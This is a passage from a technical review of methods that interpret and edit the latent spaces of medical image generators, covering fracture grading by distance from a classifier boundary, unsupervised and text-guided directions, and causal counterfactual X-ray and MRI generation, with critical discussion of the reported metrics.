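The researchers first trained a diffusion autoencoder on 12,019 CT slices without labels. Each slice was 96 × 96 pixels and centred on one vertebra, with its neighbours partly in view. The encoder reduces a slice to a code of 512 numbers, and the noise holds the remaining detail.

Next they encoded a smaller set of labelled slices and trained a linear classifier to tell healthy vertebrae from those with grade 2 or 3 fractures. They left out grade 1 because they considered the grades noisy and subjective. The classifier has a list of weights $n$, one for each latent number, and an offset $b$. Its decision boundary is the set of codes $w$ for which $n \cdot w + b = 0$. With 512 latent numbers, this boundary is a hyperplane, the equivalent of a line in two dimensions.

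The signed distance of a code from the boundary serves as the measure of severity:

$$d = \frac{n \cdot w + b}{\|n\|}$$

Here $\|n\|$ is the length of $n$, and $d$ is positive on the fractured side. Suppose a model has only two latent numbers, with $n = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1, and $b = -1$. A vertebra with the code (3, 1) lies at a distance of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 − 1 = 1.6.

To convert distances into grades, Keicher and colleagues used a linear scale that assigns grade 0 to the average distance of healthy vertebrae and grade 3 to the average distance of grade 3 vertebrae. If these averages are −2 and 4, a vertebra at distance $d$ has grade $(d + 2)/2$. The vertebra in the example gets 1.8, which rounds to grade 2.

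The same line can be used in reverse, to generate an image for a chosen grade. Grade 3 corresponds to a distance of 4, so to show this vertebra with a severe fracture, we move its code by 2.4 along $n$, to (4.44, 2.92). The decoder then generates the image from the new code and the noise from the original slice.

For a diagnosis with only two outcomes, Atad and colleagues reflect the code across the boundary, to the same distance on the other side:

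$$w' = w - 2d\,\frac{n}{\|n\|}$$

In the example, this gives (3, 1) − 3.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.08, −1.56), which lies at a distance of −1.6. The formula printed in their paper omits the factor $n/\|n\|$ and so subtracts a single number from a list of numbers. Subtracting 3.2 from each latent number would give (−0.2, −2.2), which is not the mirror image because it lies at a distance of −2.88 instead of −1.6.

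The idea of using the distance as a measurement comes from *LARGE* (Nitzan, Gal and colleagues, 2021), which used StyleGAN. In generated faces, the angle of the head rose almost linearly with the distance from a boundary between left-facing and right-facing heads (a straight line explained 92% of the variance). Two labelled images were therefore enough to convert distances into degrees. But training a linear classifier only fits a boundary that puts codes on the correct side. It does not make the distance proportional to severity, so the linear relationship has to be checked for each clinical factor.

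### How well the distance grades fractures

Keicher and colleagues scored grading with F1, which combines the share of true cases a program finds with the share of its positive calls that are correct. They averaged F1 over grades 0, 2 and 3 so that rare severe fractures counted as much as healthy vertebrae.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Grading (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from a linear layer's boundary, straight line | 0.96 | 0.44 |
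| Distance from a support vector machine's boundary, straight line | 0.93 | 0.51 |
| Same distance, cubic curve fitted to grades 0, 2 and 3 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Support vector machine trained on the grades themselves | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Fully supervised 2D network | 0.98 | 0.65 |

(A support vector machine is a linear classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides.)

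A flat boundary in a latent space learned without labels separates fractured from healthy vertebrae almost as well as a network trained for the task. The choice of generative model matters, since a support vector machine on StyleGAN codes reached an AUC of only 0.74. StyleGAN's encoder often lost the shape of the fracture, and its reconstructions had a perceptual error (LPIPS) of 0.098, compared with 0.040 for the diffusion autoencoder.

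Grading is much weaker. An earlier 3D network reached an F1 of 0.86, though on different test data. Only 220 fractures in the collection had a grade, 44 of them severe, so a few test cases can shift the score noticeably. The score also leaves out mild fractures, because the researchers counted every predicted grade below 2 as healthy. But a tool for early detection would have to recognise mild fractures, and the researchers note that osteoporosis often causes no symptoms until a fracture hurts and that early treatment prevents further fractures.

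The paper describes the method as needing only yes-or-no fracture labels, but in this experiment the researchers used grades to choose the fractured examples and needed grade 3 cases to draw the line.

The cubic curve scored 0.56, while a straight line fitted to the same three grades scored 0.42. Keicher and colleagues take this as a sign that severity does not rise linearly with distance. Equal steps along the direction may therefore not mean equal losses of height, much as equal steps in an Attri-VAE number may not add equal volumes.

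Another approach is to estimate the loss of height itself. *HealthiVert-GAN* (2025) uses a GAN to redraw a broken vertebra as it might have looked before the fracture, then measures the lost height against the redrawn bone. This is closer to the definition of the Genant scale. However, the original height is unknown, so any error in the redrawn vertebra carries over into the grade.

### When the wrong part of the image changes

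In one example, Keicher and colleagues generated images of the same piece of spine at successive fracture grades. The central vertebra, which was the one to be graded, stayed the same, while the one above it changed with the grade. They suggest that the model failed to separate fractures of neighbouring vertebrae from those of the central one, which may also explain some of the grading errors. But they add that the example shows the method's value for explanation, because the images reveal what wrongly influences the model.

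This argument has some merit. The classifier receives only the latent code, and the edit moves that code along the classifier's own weights, so there is no separate diagnostic network that might rely on features the generator fails to reproduce. A grade of 2 alone would also not have revealed the problem.

Still, the picture only raises the suspicion that the classifier responds to neighbouring vertebrae. The decoder turns the movement into an image, and it may draw the collapse in the wrong place for this patient even if the classifier usually responds to the central vertebra. A direct test would compare the grades of healthy vertebrae with fractured neighbours to those of healthy vertebrae with healthy neighbours. Higher grades in the first group would show that the classifier responds to the neighbours.

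The argument also makes the method hard to fault, because any series of images counts in its favor. On this reasoning, a sensible series shows that the model has learned what fractures look like, and a senseless one shows that the method is good at exposing mistakes. But a senseless series means the method has failed to grade that patient, and it helps only a user who looks at the images and notices which bone has changed.

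Atad and colleagues found a second case when they moved vertebrae far in the healthy direction and a piece of lung appeared in the image. They attribute this to the model in effect shifting the vertebra up the spine, where fractures are uncommon. A map of the latent codes supports this, since the codes grouped by position in the spine, although nobody had labelled the positions, and fractures clustered in the lower back. Position and fracture are correlated in the data, so the direction captured both. The grades separated better when the researchers looked only at the upper four lumbar vertebrae, which look alike. The researchers suggest using separate models for different parts of the spine.

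A classifier's weights can point in a misleading direction even when the factors are independent. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Navigating Neural Space*. Suppose the first latent number is fracture severity plus image brightness, and the second is brightness alone. Brightness has a variance of 1, and each number also contains independent noise with a variance of 0.1. The best linear classifier for fractures then has weights proportional to (1.1, −1), although severity affects only the first number, because subtracting the second cancels most of the brightness in the first.

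These weights are excellent for detecting fractures but poor for editing images, because moving a code by (1.1, −1) raises severity by 2.1 but also lowers brightness by 1. The difference between the average codes of fractured and healthy vertebrae is proportional to (1, 0), and moving a code in that direction changes only severity.

Pahde and colleagues tested this in image classifiers by adding timestamps to photographs of skin lesions and extra brightness to X-rays of children's hands. Comparing a network's response to the same image with and without the addition gave them the true direction. The classifier's weights separated the images better than the difference of averages did, but they matched the true direction less well in every convolutional layer of the network they examined, so a high AUC is not a reason to edit along a classifier's weights.

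They also used the directions to retrain networks that had learned to rely on the timestamp. In one network, the timestamp's share of relevance in a heat map fell from 62% to 26% when they used the difference of averages, but only to between 54% and 60% when they used the weights of various classifiers. In two other networks, neither method changed it much. The difference of averages can also pick up features that correlate with the disease. If most fractured vertebrae come from the lower back, their average code will differ from the healthy average in position as well as severity.

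### Discs, retinas, lungs and brains

Atad and colleagues also trained diffusion autoencoders for other kinds of images. They graded the wear of spinal discs on MRI, diabetic damage in photographs of the retina, and fluid in the lungs on chest X-rays, and tested whether the model could detect swelling around brain tumours. The table compares the range of results from two linear classifiers on the latent codes with those of DenseNet121, a conventional network they trained from scratch on the labelled images. The last column is calculated from the number of images with each grade.

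| Condition | AUC, latent code | AUC, DenseNet121 | Average error in grades, latent code | Average error, DenseNet121 | Average error if every image got the middle grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disc wear (5 grades) | 0.65–0.67 | 0.64 | 0.87–0.89 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Diabetic retina damage (5 grades) | 0.82–0.83 | 0.81 | 0.71–0.72 | 0.75 | 1.18 |
| Fluid in the lungs (4 grades) | 0.68–0.69 | – | 0.77 | – | 0.87 |
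| Swelling around brain tumours (yes or no) | 0.57–0.63 | 0.49 | – | – | – |

Atad and colleagues describe their results as comparable to those of the supervised network. This is true, but for discs, both methods did only slightly better than giving every disc the middle grade. The F1 for detecting worn discs was 0.93, but 85% of the discs counted as worn, so labeling every disc as worn would score about 0.92. The retina results are clearly better than guessing.

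A clinician who reviewed the edited images found several faults. One disc that the model had moved to the worst grade had lost only a little signal and almost no height, so it looked more like the second-lowest grade. Retinas became blurred as they were edited from diseased to healthy. In the brain images, swelling sometimes only partly disappeared, and the brain changed size with it. The researchers suspect that the model had linked swelling to the height at which the slice cuts through the head.

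Using a whole scan avoids that particular problem. In *Latent Diffusion Autoencoders*, Lozupone, Bria and colleagues (2025) built a 3D version for brain MRI. Running a diffusion model on full volumes is slow, so they first trained an autoencoder to compress each scan about 170-fold, then ran the diffusion model on the compressed scans, which was 20 times faster. A separate encoder reduces the original scan to 768 numbers.

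Using these numbers, a linear classifier distinguished people with Alzheimer's disease from cognitively healthy people with an AUC of 0.89, and a linear model predicted age with an average error of 4.2 years. Predicting the average age for everyone would give an average error of nearly 6 years, judging by the spread of ages in the data. To edit a scan, Lozupone and colleagues move its code along the classifier's weight vector, and they describe the resulting anatomical changes as plausible. Pahde and colleagues warn against using a classifier's weight vector as the direction.

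Das, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *AD-DAE*, try to confine such changes to a chosen part of the latent code and of the brain. Their model predicts a later scan from an earlier one. It converts the number of years ahead and the person's cognitive status into a shift, which it adds only to a reserved block at the start of the code. The rest of the code, meant to hold the person's individual anatomy, stays fixed. During training, a second network must recover the years and the status from the scans before and after the shift and from the difference between them. A mask limits this difference to a box around the ventricles, the hippocampus and the amygdala, where early changes in Alzheimer's disease are most visible.

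The mask is a sensible response to the kind of error Keicher and colleagues found, and they had suggested masking themselves. But it cannot separate ageing from disease, because both widen the ventricles inside the box. It also limits what the model can reveal, because the researchers decided beforehand where progression should appear. The encoder may still store signs of disease outside the reserved block.

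### Directions found without labels

Some methods look for directions first and name them afterwards, whereas those above start with a named condition and look for its direction. Schön, Selvan and Petersen (2022), in *Interpreting Latent Spaces of Generative Models for Medical Images using Unsupervised Methods*, applied such an unsupervised method to 246,016 chest CT slices from 1,010 patients. They trained a GAN and a VAE, each with a 32-dimensional latent space, and searched for up to 100 directions in each.

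The search program draws a random code, shifts it along one of the candidate directions, and decodes the original and shifted codes into images. A second network predicts the direction and size of the shift from the two images. Training adjusts the directions and the network together, which favours directions whose effects are easy to tell apart and similar for every image. With 100 directions, the network identified the correct one in 93% to 99% of cases.

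The first author then watched eight animations for each direction, wrote down a preliminary label and checked it on eight still images. Eight labels recurred: width, height, size, rotation, vertical position, thickness, breast size, and position along the body. According to the paper, this author had no formal training in reading medical images, and an experienced reader might have found more. The paper also leaves out directions that mixed several changes with none dominant.

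None of the eight directions is a disease, although the scans came from diagnosis and screening for lung cancer. The generative models may have dropped small nodules, and the guessing game rewards large changes that are easy to recognise. A direction's name also depends heavily on the person who chooses it. The change named "breast size" could also be called "sex" or "body weight", and Schön and colleagues propose using their directions to correct imbalances in both.

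The researchers regard the directions as validated because the same eight appeared in the GAN and the VAE. This makes it unlikely that a quirk of one model produced them. But both models learned from the same scans, so any correlation in the data would affect both, and the same person named the directions in each model.

In *Concept-based reasoning in medical imaging*, Vats, Pedersen and Mohammed (2023) trained StyleGAN2 on 200,000 images from capsule endoscopy, in which the patient swallows a small camera. They decomposed the model's latent space into 512 candidate directions. A gastroenterologist with 28 years of experience looked at images generated for each candidate and helped to name the directions. Those useful for finding disease represented inflammation (mild and severe), changes in blood vessels, ulcers and polyps. Others represented debris, fluid, the part of the gut or the type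 of capsule. Vats and colleagues relied on their own earlier study for evidence that the synthetic images were clinically plausible.

They then used the named directions to explain a classifier that labels images as normal or abnormal. For each abnormal image, an encoder estimates a latent code and the program returns the named direction closest to that code, so a clinician sees the word "ulcer" or "polyp" next to the diagnosis.

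This procedure does not use the classifier, since the encoder receives only the image and its training loss does not include the classifier's output or internal workings. The procedure would therefore give the same explanation for a classifier that recognised ulcers by their edges as for one that recognised them by the type of capsule.

The encoder's training also assumes that the named directions are independent and at right angles to each other, and that each image shows only one relevant abnormality. But inflammation and ulcers often occur together in ulcerative colitis, which many of the patients had. Schön and colleagues found that forcing their directions to be at right angles increased entanglement.

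*DiffEx* (2025) links the search more closely to the classifier by combining the classifier's prediction with a diffusion model's latent code before learning distinct directions. It applies this method to microscope images of cells.

Other researchers want to automate the naming. *MedConcept* (2026) notes that review by medical professionals is costly and prone to observer bias. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a code as a longer list in which only a few entries are active at a time. It then gives each entry the most similar term from a medical vocabulary. This matching always produces a term, even if the vocabulary lacks the right one. *Med-SegLens* (2026) describes features inside networks that outline brain tumours by measurements such as depth within the brain or closeness to its edge. Anyone can recompute these measurements, which is an advantage over one person's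 impression, but they only describe where a feature is active, not what it responds to there.

### Directions given by a text prompt

With a text-to-image model, the user names the factor before seeing any images. In *Language-Guided Trajectory Traversal in Disentangled Stable Diffusion Latent Space*, TehraniNasab, Kumar and Arbel (2025) used Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that generates images from text. They turned the labels of chest X-rays and skin images into short captions and trained the model further on the captioned images.

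To make a traversal, the model first generates an image in 50 denoising steps from a prompt that describes a normal chest X-ray. It then starts again from the same noise, but partway through, the prompt is switched to one that mentions, for example, a pleural effusion. A late switch barely changes the image, an earlier one makes the effusion more prominent, and a very early one also changes the patient's anatomy. Switching at nine different steps gives nine points along a path.

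The paths curved, since the direction from the starting image to each point changed along the way. This need not contradict the straight directions Nitzan and colleagues found, because the points here are the model's denoised images in compressed form, not compact codes like those of a diffusion autoencoder.

To score the edits, TehraniNasab and colleagues trained a classifier for each attribute. An edit succeeds if it changes the output of its attribute's classifier more than edits of the other attributes do, while the other attributes stay the same. The success rate was 78% for effusions and 89% for medical devices. On skin images it ranged from 59% for ink marks on melanomas to 99% for gel bubbles.

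The X-ray figures cover only these two attributes, so an effusion edit that also enlarged the heart could count as a success. The classifiers also make mistakes, with an accuracy of 80% for effusions and 86% for devices. Adding an effusion changed the image far more than adding a device, with an LPIPS of 0.24 compared with 0.05. An effusion may well cover more of the image, but LPIPS does not separate the effusion from other changes. The starting images were synthetic, so these results do not show how well the method preserves a real patient's anatomy.

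In *Leveraging Vision-Language Foundation Models to Reveal Hidden Image-Attribute Relationships in Medical Imaging*, Kumar, Pertzov and colleagues (2025) edited real X-rays with a version of Stable Diffusion that they had adapted to 170,333 images from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection. Each image's caption gave age, race, sex and findings. To edit an X-ray, they recovered the noise that regenerates it and then changed the caption.

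Researchers gave a model X-rays of patients with an enlarged heart and medical devices, and asked it for the same images without the enlarged heart. In the edited images, the heart was smaller and the pacemaker was gone, but tubes and other devices remained. The training captions had never mentioned pacemakers, only "support devices", so the model must have learned from the images that pacemakers and enlarged hearts tend to occur together.

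The link has a medical basis, because people with enlarged hearts often receive pacemakers and long-term pacing can enlarge the heart. But a smaller heart would not remove an implanted pacemaker, and some patients need one for reasons that an X-ray does not show. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the model can uncover relationships that the labels do not record, and that its edits may reflect spurious correlations instead of causes. They illustrate the finding with example images and do not report how often it occurs.

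Their scores could not have revealed the removal of a pacemaker. Compared with an earlier model built on an explicit causal graph, their disease edits changed the output of a disease classifier more (0.89 against 0.81) and stayed closer to the original image (LPIPS 0.12 against 0.17). Removing a pacemaker changes only a small area, so it barely affects LPIPS. It might even improve the classifier score, if the classifier also associates pacemakers with disease.

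When the researchers raised a patient's age and left the findings out of the caption, the edited X-ray also showed changes in pleural effusion. They had designed the model to fill in whatever the caption leaves out, and they see this effect as consistent with the earlier model's causal graph, in which age influences effusion. The same mechanism wrongly removed the pacemaker.

### Separating common from disease-specific factors

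A direction describes one change that applies to every patient. *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* instead splits each image's StyleGAN2 code into a common part, shared with a comparison group, and a salient part, specific to the image's own group. The two parts must add up to the original code. In one experiment, the groups were brain slices with and without a tumour.

Two further networks enforce the split. One is trained to identify an image's group from its common part, and the other to predict the salient part from the common part. Training favours splits that make both fail. To add a tumour to a healthy slice, the program combines the slice's common part with the salient part from a slice with a tumour. The method uses no diagnostic classifier, so the edits cannot inherit a classifier's shortcuts.

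A simple classifier identified the group from the common part in 58% of cases, where 50% would be ideal, and from the salient part in 95%. The best figures among three earlier methods were 65% and 92%. A separate classifier assigned 94% of the edited images to the intended group, or 91% after a further step sharpened fine detail.

The researchers also trained the method without the network that predicts the salient part. The figures for the code were only slightly worse, at 64% and 92%, but the success rate of the edits fell from 94% to 64%. As in Attri-VAE, scores computed on latent codes were a poor predictor of the decoder's output.

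When both groups have a disease, each group needs its own salient part. For two retinal conditions, diabetic macular oedema and drusen, the success rate was 88% with two salient parts and 63% with one.

The drawback of leaving out the classifier is that the method explains the difference between two groups of images rather than a particular diagnosis. Like the attribute code in ICAM-reg, the salient part will also capture anything else that differs between the groups. If slices without a tumour tend to come from the top or bottom of the brain, slice position will become part of the "tumour" factor, much like the changes in brain size that the clinician noticed in the edits by Atad and colleagues.

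The paper concedes that the method is not identifiable without strong assumptions and cannot discover causes. It suggests adding prior knowledge or repeated scans of the same patients to constrain the split.

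## Counterfactual images from causal models

Researchers can add prior knowledge by drawing a causal graph, in which arrows show which clinical factors influence which others. The methods described so far look for these factors inside the latent code and have trouble separating correlated ones. In a causal model, the generator receives each patient's recorded age, sex and diagnosis as inputs separate from the code. The factors can then be as strongly correlated with each other as they are in real patients. The code must still be independent of them, because it should hold only what they don't explain, such as the shape of the patient's ribs.

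The arrows also determine what an edit can change. If an arrow runs from age to ventricle volume, making a brain older also enlarges its ventricles. Severity and sharpness are correlated only by accident, so there is no arrow between them, and changing one does not change the other.

### One X-ray in three steps

The framework comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In a structural causal model, a function computes each variable from its direct causes, called parents, and a noise term that stands for everything else. For an image $x$ with parents $pa$ and noise $u$,

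$$x = f(pa, u)$$

Here $f$ is the generator and $u$ is the latent code. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, drew this graph by hand for chest X-rays:

$$\text{age} \to \text{effusion} \to \text{view}, \qquad \{\text{sex, age, effusion, view}\} \to \text{image}$$

The view is the direction of the beam, which usually passes from back to front (PA) in patients who can stand and from front to back (AP) in patients lying down. The arrow from effusion to view is there because people with fluid around the lungs are less mobile.

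Take a 60-year-old woman with no effusion and a PA image. How would her X-ray look if she had one? Pearl's procedure has three steps:

1. Abduction finds the noise terms that fit what happened. For the image, this means running the generator backwards with her actual factors to get her code $u$. For the view, the model draws a random number between 0 and 1 and assigns AP if the number falls below the share of AP images among similar patients. Suppose that share is 40% without an effusion and 60% with one. Her image was PA, so her number lies between 0.4 and 1.
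2. Action sets effusion to "present" and cuts the arrow from age to effusion. Her age and sex stay the same. Her view becomes AP if her number is below 0.6, which has a probability of (0.6 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or one third.
3. Prediction runs the generator forwards with the same code $u$ and the new factors.

Xing and colleagues tried this on 1,500 images, and the graph changed the view in 307 of them. In those cases, the edits that changed the view added or removed the effusion 83% of the time, the same rate as edits that held the view fixed, but they were harder to reverse and less realistic. Holding the view fixed is better for seeing what fluid looks like in this chest, whereas letting it change shows the image the hospital would probably have taken.

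### Three tests without a true answer

With no true counterfactual to compare against, Miguel Monteiro and colleagues proposed in 2023 to test properties that any correct one must have. Write $F(x, pa, pa^*)$ for the image that the three steps produce when the factors change from $pa$ to $pa^*$:

- Composition: changing nothing should return the same image, so $F(x, pa, pa)$ should equal $x$.
- Reversibility: changing a factor and then changing it back should restore the original, so $F(F(x, pa, pa^*), pa^*, pa)$ should equal $x$.
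- Effectiveness: the edited image should show the requested factor. A pseudo-oracle, a classifier trained on real images, reads the factor from $F(x, pa, pa^*)$.

Researchers usually score the first two tests with LPIPS. The tests are useful only together, because a generator that always returns the original image passes the first two perfectly, and one that generates an image of a different patient with the requested effusion passes the third.

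Even then, the metrics miss some failures. In *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (2026), Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues trained a model on photographs of faces, and it gave many different people much the same edited face. Effectiveness did not reveal this, because the edited faces had the requested attribute. The perceptual distance from the original did not reveal it either, because it was about what a proper edit would produce.

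The pseudo-oracle is the weakest part of the procedure. Xing and colleagues' classifiers identified the view and the patient's sex in real X-rays with AUCs of at least 0.99, but the AUC for effusion was 0.86 on PA images and 0.81 on AP images. Effusion is the only disease among the four factors, so the score is least reliable for the edit clinicians care about most.

### RadCF and the hierarchical VAE

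Xing and colleagues' own generator, RadCF, uses flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. An autoencoder compresses the X-ray to $z_0$, and training mixes this with pure noise $z_1$:

$$z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,z_1$$

A network receives the mixture and the patient's factors and learns to predict $z_1 - z_0$, the direction from image to noise. For abduction, RadCF follows these directions from the compressed image to noise in 200 steps, using the actual factors. The resulting noise is the code $u$. For prediction, it takes 200 steps back with the changed factors. Neither step can recover detail that the autoencoder drops when it compresses the image.

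The researchers compared RadCF with a hierarchical VAE (a VAE with many layers of latent code), a diffusion model, and a flow that works directly on pixels. The images came from NIH-14, a public American collection. These are the results for adding or removing an effusion, with KID multiplied by 100:

| Model | Effusion changed | Sex preserved | Error in age | Composition (LPIPS) | Reversibility (LPIPS) | KID |
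|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical VAE | 0.991 | 0.771 | 14.7 years | 0.045 | 0.246 | 12.82 |
| Diffusion | 0.338 | 0.977 | 5.6 years | 0.032 | 0.058 | 1.61 |
| Pixel-level flow | 0.497 | 0.977 | 5.8 years | 0.011 | 0.034 | 1.24 |
| RadCF | 0.659 | 0.968 | 5.8 years | 0.017 | 0.039 | 0.83 |

The hierarchical VAE was easily the most effective, but nearly a quarter of its edits also changed the sex that the classifier predicted from the image, and its images were by far the least realistic. RadCF failed to change the effusion in about a third of cases but caused few unwanted changes elsewhere. Its age error was 5.8 years, close to the age classifier's error of 5.1 years on real images.

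The figure of 0.991 also needs explaining, because after ordinary training the researchers fine-tuned the hierarchical VAE to satisfy a panel of five classifiers, a task very similar to the test. When they rescored all the effusion edits with six outside evaluators, the hierarchical VAE succeeded in 63% to 77% of cases and RadCF in 32% to 47%. Without the fine-tuning, the hierarchical VAE succeeded in at most 44%.

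Both models lost a similar number of points, so training with classifiers cannot be the whole reason for the drop. The original pseudo-oracle seems to have inflated every method's score. The methods' ranking hardly changed between evaluators, which supports using pseudo-oracles to compare methods, but not to claim that "RadCF succeeds in 66% of cases", since the same images scored 32% under another evaluator. The paper's text describes RadCF as consistently at the top, but its table ranks the fine-tuned hierarchical VAE first under all six evaluators.

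RadCF did better on factors that affect the whole image, changing the view in 99.6% of cases and the sex in 96.4%. But after a change of view, the classifier identified the correct effusion status in only 73% of images, compared with 83% after a change of age. Some view edits may therefore add or hide fluid, which matters because Xing and colleagues also use view edits to look for shortcuts in a diagnostic classifier.

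Much of the paper is about adapting a generator to a new hospital with little data. The researchers first trained RadCF on 223,414 X-rays from Stanford, then adjusted the autoencoder and a small set of added weights on NIH-14. With 5% of the NIH-14 training images, the adapted model changed the view in 99% of cases, compared with 68% for a model trained from scratch on the same images. The benefit is doubtful for effusions. The adapted model succeeded in 57% of cases with 5% of the images and 43% with 10%. With all the images, it succeeded in 56%, compared with 63% for the model trained from scratch.

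Adapting the autoencoder mattered most for preserving the patient's anatomy, reducing composition error from 0.092 to 0.015. Without this adaptation, the lungs looked distorted even when no change was requested.

They also added support devices as a fifth factor for BRAX, a Brazilian collection. A factor in the graph can be held fixed, so in principle this addresses the problem Kumar and colleagues found, where a pacemaker disappeared along with an enlarged heart. After effusion edits, a classifier identified device status correctly in 79% of images, but this is hard to interpret because the classifier had an AUC of only 0.74 on PA images. The device label also doesn't distinguish a pacemaker from a tube.

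### How independent the code is

The approach relies on the code containing no information about the factors. If the code still records that the patient was lying down, changing the view to "standing" gives the generator conflicting inputs.

Xing and colleagues tested this by training linear classifiers to predict each factor from the code alone. An AUC of 0.5 would mean that they found nothing. The RadCF version in this test had an adapted flow but the original autoencoder:

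| Model | View | Sex | Effusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow that receives no factors | 0.995 | 0.817 | 0.636 |
| Pixel-level flow | 0.972 | 0.832 | 0.833 |
| RadCF | 0.967 | 0.761 | 0.571 |

Giving the generator the factors barely reduced the information about the view in the code. The result for effusion is much better, at 0.571, although a nonlinear classifier might detect more. RadCF's view edits still nearly always succeeded, so the generator must usually use the view it is given rather than the trace of the original view in the code. But a label such as "everything except view, sex, age and effusion" would be false for this code.

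The remaining dependence is better evidence of imperfect training than of a false independence assumption. Xing and colleagues treat it as a sign that the assumption may not hold in the data, but a perfectly trained conditional flow maps the images for each combination of factors to the same noise distribution, so its codes would be independent of the factors whatever the real causes were.

### Attribute amplification

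An edit can change the intended factor but also exaggerate others, a problem called attribute amplification. For example, adding an effusion to a man's X-ray may make the image look more typically male than the original. The pseudo-oracle still classifies the image as male, so the edit passes a test of whether sex was preserved.

When Xing and colleagues changed only the patient's age, the classifier identified effusion status correctly in 96% of the hierarchical VAE's images, compared with 83% to 88% for the other three models. The classifier is often wrong on real X-rays, so it probably did this well only because the hierarchical VAE made effusions, or healthy lungs, more obvious than they really are.

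Tian Xia and colleagues described the problem in 2024 and traced it to fine-tuning against predictors, which rewards the generator when classifiers predict the intended value of every factor, including those that should stay the same. The reward increases as the signs of those factors become more blatant. They proposed a softer version of the fine-tuning. It reduced the unwanted rise in a classifier's AUC for other attributes from 9.0 percentage points to 5.7 on X-rays edited to change the patient's sex.

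Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, found a second cause in diffusion models, which can amplify attributes without any such fine-tuning. At each denoising step, the network predicts the noise twice, once with the factors $c$ and once with a blank ∅ in their place. The program then combines the two predictions:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(x_t, \varnothing) + \omega\,\big[\epsilon(x_t, c) - \epsilon(x_t, \varnothing)\big]$$

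The term in brackets is the push that the factors give the image. A guidance weight ω of 1 applies this push as the network learned it. Researchers often choose a larger weight because edits are usually too weak otherwise. But $c$ contains all the factors, so the weight amplifies all of them. If sex contributes 2 units of push and race 1, a weight of 3 raises them to 6 and 3, even though the user asked to change only sex.

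The remedy is to split the factors into groups and give each group its own weight:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(x_t, \varnothing) + \sum_m \omega_m\,\big[\epsilon(x_t, c^{(m)}) - \epsilon(x_t, \varnothing)\big]$$

In $c^{(m)}$, everything outside group $m$ is blank. Xia and colleagues mostly use two groups, one with the edited factor and anything downstream of it in the causal graph, and the other with the rest. The model needs no retraining, but each step takes three network evaluations instead of two.

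They tested this on chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and on mammograms from EMBED, an American dataset where some images show circular skin markers. The table gives the AUC of classifiers that predict each factor from the edited images, with their AUC on real images for comparison.

| Edit | Factor read | Real images | Weight 1 | Weight 3 for all | Weight 3 for the edited factor, 1.2 for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
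| Effusion | Effusion | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Effusion | Sex | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Effusion | Race | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Breast density | Density | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Breast density | Skin marker | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Skin marker | Skin marker | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Skin marker | Density | 0.94 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

With a single weight of 3, editing effusion makes race easier to identify than it is in real X-rays. In one mammogram, changing the density also added unrelated skin markers. Separate weights remove these side effects and make edits easier to undo. When an effusion edit was applied and then reversed, the perceptual error was 0.29 with the single weight and 0.22 with separate weights.

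Xia and colleagues measure success by how little the other factors move from their values at weight 1. Real images seem a better standard. By that standard, the mammogram results are excellent, but the X-ray results are mixed. The score for race is 0.79 after a factored edit and 0.86 in real X-rays, so the edit has weakened the signs of race instead of exaggerating them. The edit does exaggerate the effusion, which a classifier detects almost without error and which is therefore more obvious than in most patients.

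The factored formula assumes the groups are independent of each other once the noisy image $x_t$ is known, at every noise level. At the highest level, the image is practically pure noise and contains no information about the patient, so the groups must then be independent in the population. The factors in the X-rays and mammograms nearly meet this requirement, with correlations between −0.15 and 0.12. The assumption would fail badly for age and ventricle volume with a correlation of 0.8. The researchers advise putting strongly linked factors in the same group, where they share a weight and can amplify each other again.

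### Confining the change to one structure

Another way to limit side effects is to control where the image changes. RadEdit, a text-guided editor for X-rays, can use a mask to mark the area to alter. Xing and colleagues compared it on 1,000 images with a version they had adapted to take recorded factors in place of both text and a mask. The masked edits were easier to reverse, with an error of 0.11 compared with 0.17, and slightly more realistic, but they changed the effusion less often, in 57% of cases compared with 68%. Someone also has to supply the mask, and a mask does not help with a factor such as age that affects the whole chest.

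*Segmentor-Guided Counterfactual Fine-Tuning* (Xia, Sinclair and colleagues, 2025) replaces the classifiers in the fine-tuning step with a segmentation network, which outlines a structure such as a lung. A user can request a lung of a certain area without drawing it. A segmentation network suits measurements better than a classifier does. However, a generator fine-tuned against one segmentation network must be evaluated with a different one, for the same reason that the hierarchical VAE needed outside evaluators.

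For brain MRI, Vishnubhatla and colleagues aligned all the scans to a standard brain, so that the ventricles lie in nearly the same place in each, and let the model learn a spatial pattern for every factor. A request for larger ventricles therefore specifies a location as well as an amount. They requested ventricles at the 95th percentile of volume, an average increase of about 50 ml, and compared two ways of editing with the same trained model.

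One method makes the usual round trip from image to noise and back. The other skips abduction of the image code. It starts from the compressed scan and, at each step, moves it by the difference between the directions the model predicts for the new and old factors. If the factors are the same, the difference is zero and the compressed scan cannot change.

| Result | Round trip | Direct edit |
|---|---|---|
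| Average increase in ventricle volume | 41 ml | 24 ml |
| Share of the requested increase | 82% | 47% |
| Error with no change requested (LPIPS) | 0.051 | 0.022 |
| Error after making and undoing the change (LPIPS) | 0.435 | 0.047 |
| Unstable images | 15 of 273 | 0 of 273 |

These figures come from measuring the edited chamber, which the studies of Attri-VAE did not do. Neither method delivers the requested volume. The direct edit is much easier to undo, but partly because it changed less. For a researcher who wants to simulate atrophy of a certain size, 47% is a serious shortfall, and an error of 0.435 after undoing the edit means that the original brain is often not recovered.

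### Two models that agree on all the data

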